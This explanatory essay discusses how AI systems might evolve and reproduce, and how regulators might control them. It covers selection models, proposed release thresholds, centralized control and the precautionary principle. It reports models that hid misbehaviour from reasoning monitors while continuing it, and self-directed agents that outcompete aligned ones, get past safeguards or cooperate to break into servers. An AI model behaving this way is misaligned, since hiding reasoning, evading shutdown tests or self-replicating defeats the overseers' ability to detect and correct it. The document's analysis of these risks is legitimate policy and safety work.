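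Some evidence suggests that pressure can produce pretence. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it. Because this happened during training, the experiment supports the idea that penalties can backfire, but not the theoretical model's account of competing types.

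#### After the restrictions end

Controls can change which types are common, but once they end, the type that leaves the most copies in the new conditions has the advantage. Suppose people then help all AI systems equally, and fully aligned systems leave 5% fewer copies than self-directed ones in each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment). After 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation in the model, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed systems falls to about 0.95⁵⁰ = 7.7% of its starting value.

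Alignment can last if people keep favouring the systems that help them. In the model, a fault sometimes disables a whole family of AI systems at once, and people can choose which ones to restore. If people always restore aligned systems and never self-directed ones, and no system can restore itself, selection favours a share of aligned behaviour equal to the chance of a fault per cycle divided by the competitive disadvantage of alignment. With a 2% chance and a 10% disadvantage, that share is 20%. Giving aligned systems extra resources in normal times raises the share. In this example, selection would favour full alignment once those resources offset 8 percentage points of the disadvantage.

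Change can also be slow. In three simulations in which people kept favouring aligned systems after controls ended, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87% for the first human generation, although it was falling towards a final level of between 20% and 48%. The median time to get close to that level was 12 to 45 human generations. This was much slower than in the first example because people's help partly offset the disadvantage of being aligned.

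These numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. As Lo and Zhao say, the costs and error rates are hard to estimate, and the systems in the model do not plan ahead. The analysis of penalties also leaves out shared faults and rewards. Like Eicher's simulations, it does not include the possibility of retraining a misbehaving model.

### Thresholds for systems that can evolve

Rana and Singh want regulators to act before a system reaches this stage. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would test whether an AI system, together with its tools and memory, contains a working evolutionary loop, using the five checks described in the first section. They think this is needed because agents can now rewrite their own prompts, skills and memories during a single run. Existing rules mostly cover what one model can do and how people intend to use it.

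For high-impact agents, they propose tying release to these requirements:

- The agent cannot acquire cloud computing resources on its own.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Each variant carries a digital signature that its developer can revoke.
- The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect.
- An independent system logs its high-risk actions.
- The agent passes shutdown tests, chosen in advance, under unfamiliar conditions.

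The first two are clear enough to audit, at least in principle. The others are more open to dispute because someone has to decide how strong a sandbox must be and how many shutdown tests are enough. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but their letter gives no numbers. A regulator could start by setting a maximum reproduction number in a closed test and a limit on how much copies may inherit from agents that got past a safeguard.

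Even then, testing one system at a time would not be enough. Cadotte shows that two lines of agents can each decline alone but grow together. Suppose each agent leaves 0.5 copies by itself and enables the other kind to make 0.7 more, perhaps because one kind finds vulnerable servers and the other breaks into them. If the two kinds are equally numerous, each grows by 20% per generation. Testing either kind alone would give a reproduction number of 0.5 and miss this growth.

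### Central control and its price

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists specific proposals from their paper, including human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, reviews of where model modifications came from, routine tests for deception, licensing and staged releases. They do not oppose all artificial evolution. KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a press release from Steels's academy, describes evolution in a closed sandbox as a useful way to find solutions.

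*Robot Evolution* suggested an earlier plan of this kind, in which evolving robots would reproduce only in one or a few centres. The centres would cap the robots' numbers, test offspring before release and be able to shut the process down. This is plausible for robots because they need parts and a place to assemble them. But AI software needs only a suitable computer, and many people already have copies of open models. Complete control over copying those models is probably unachievable, though governments could still control access to the largest computing clusters.

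Incomplete control can work, even though the belief that it will breed resistance leads people to demand complete control. Pink bollworm control in the United States was incomplete but worked because farmers and scientists combined measures and kept the number of resistant survivors low. Incomplete limits on AI reproduction could also be worthwhile if they keep reproduction numbers below 1 or reduce the number of releases.

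Boudry objects to the precautionary principle that Müller and colleagues use to support early action. Besides nuclear power, his examples of harmful caution include opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more of them. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may justify an exception. The version of the principle that Müller and colleagues quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, refers to "cost-effective measures", so it doesn't support control regardless of expense.

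The proposals vary a lot in how much they would burden legitimate users. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, would burden them little, since few people have a legitimate use for software that spreads to other people's computers. Requiring central approval for every copy of a model would affect anyone who downloads an open model to study or adapt it.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about how much regulators can foresee. They say that people knew all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before COVID-19 and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts this, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which escaped AI systems will cause trouble. If he is right, limits on reproduction will miss some routes, and regulators will also need ways to find and remove the agents that get through.
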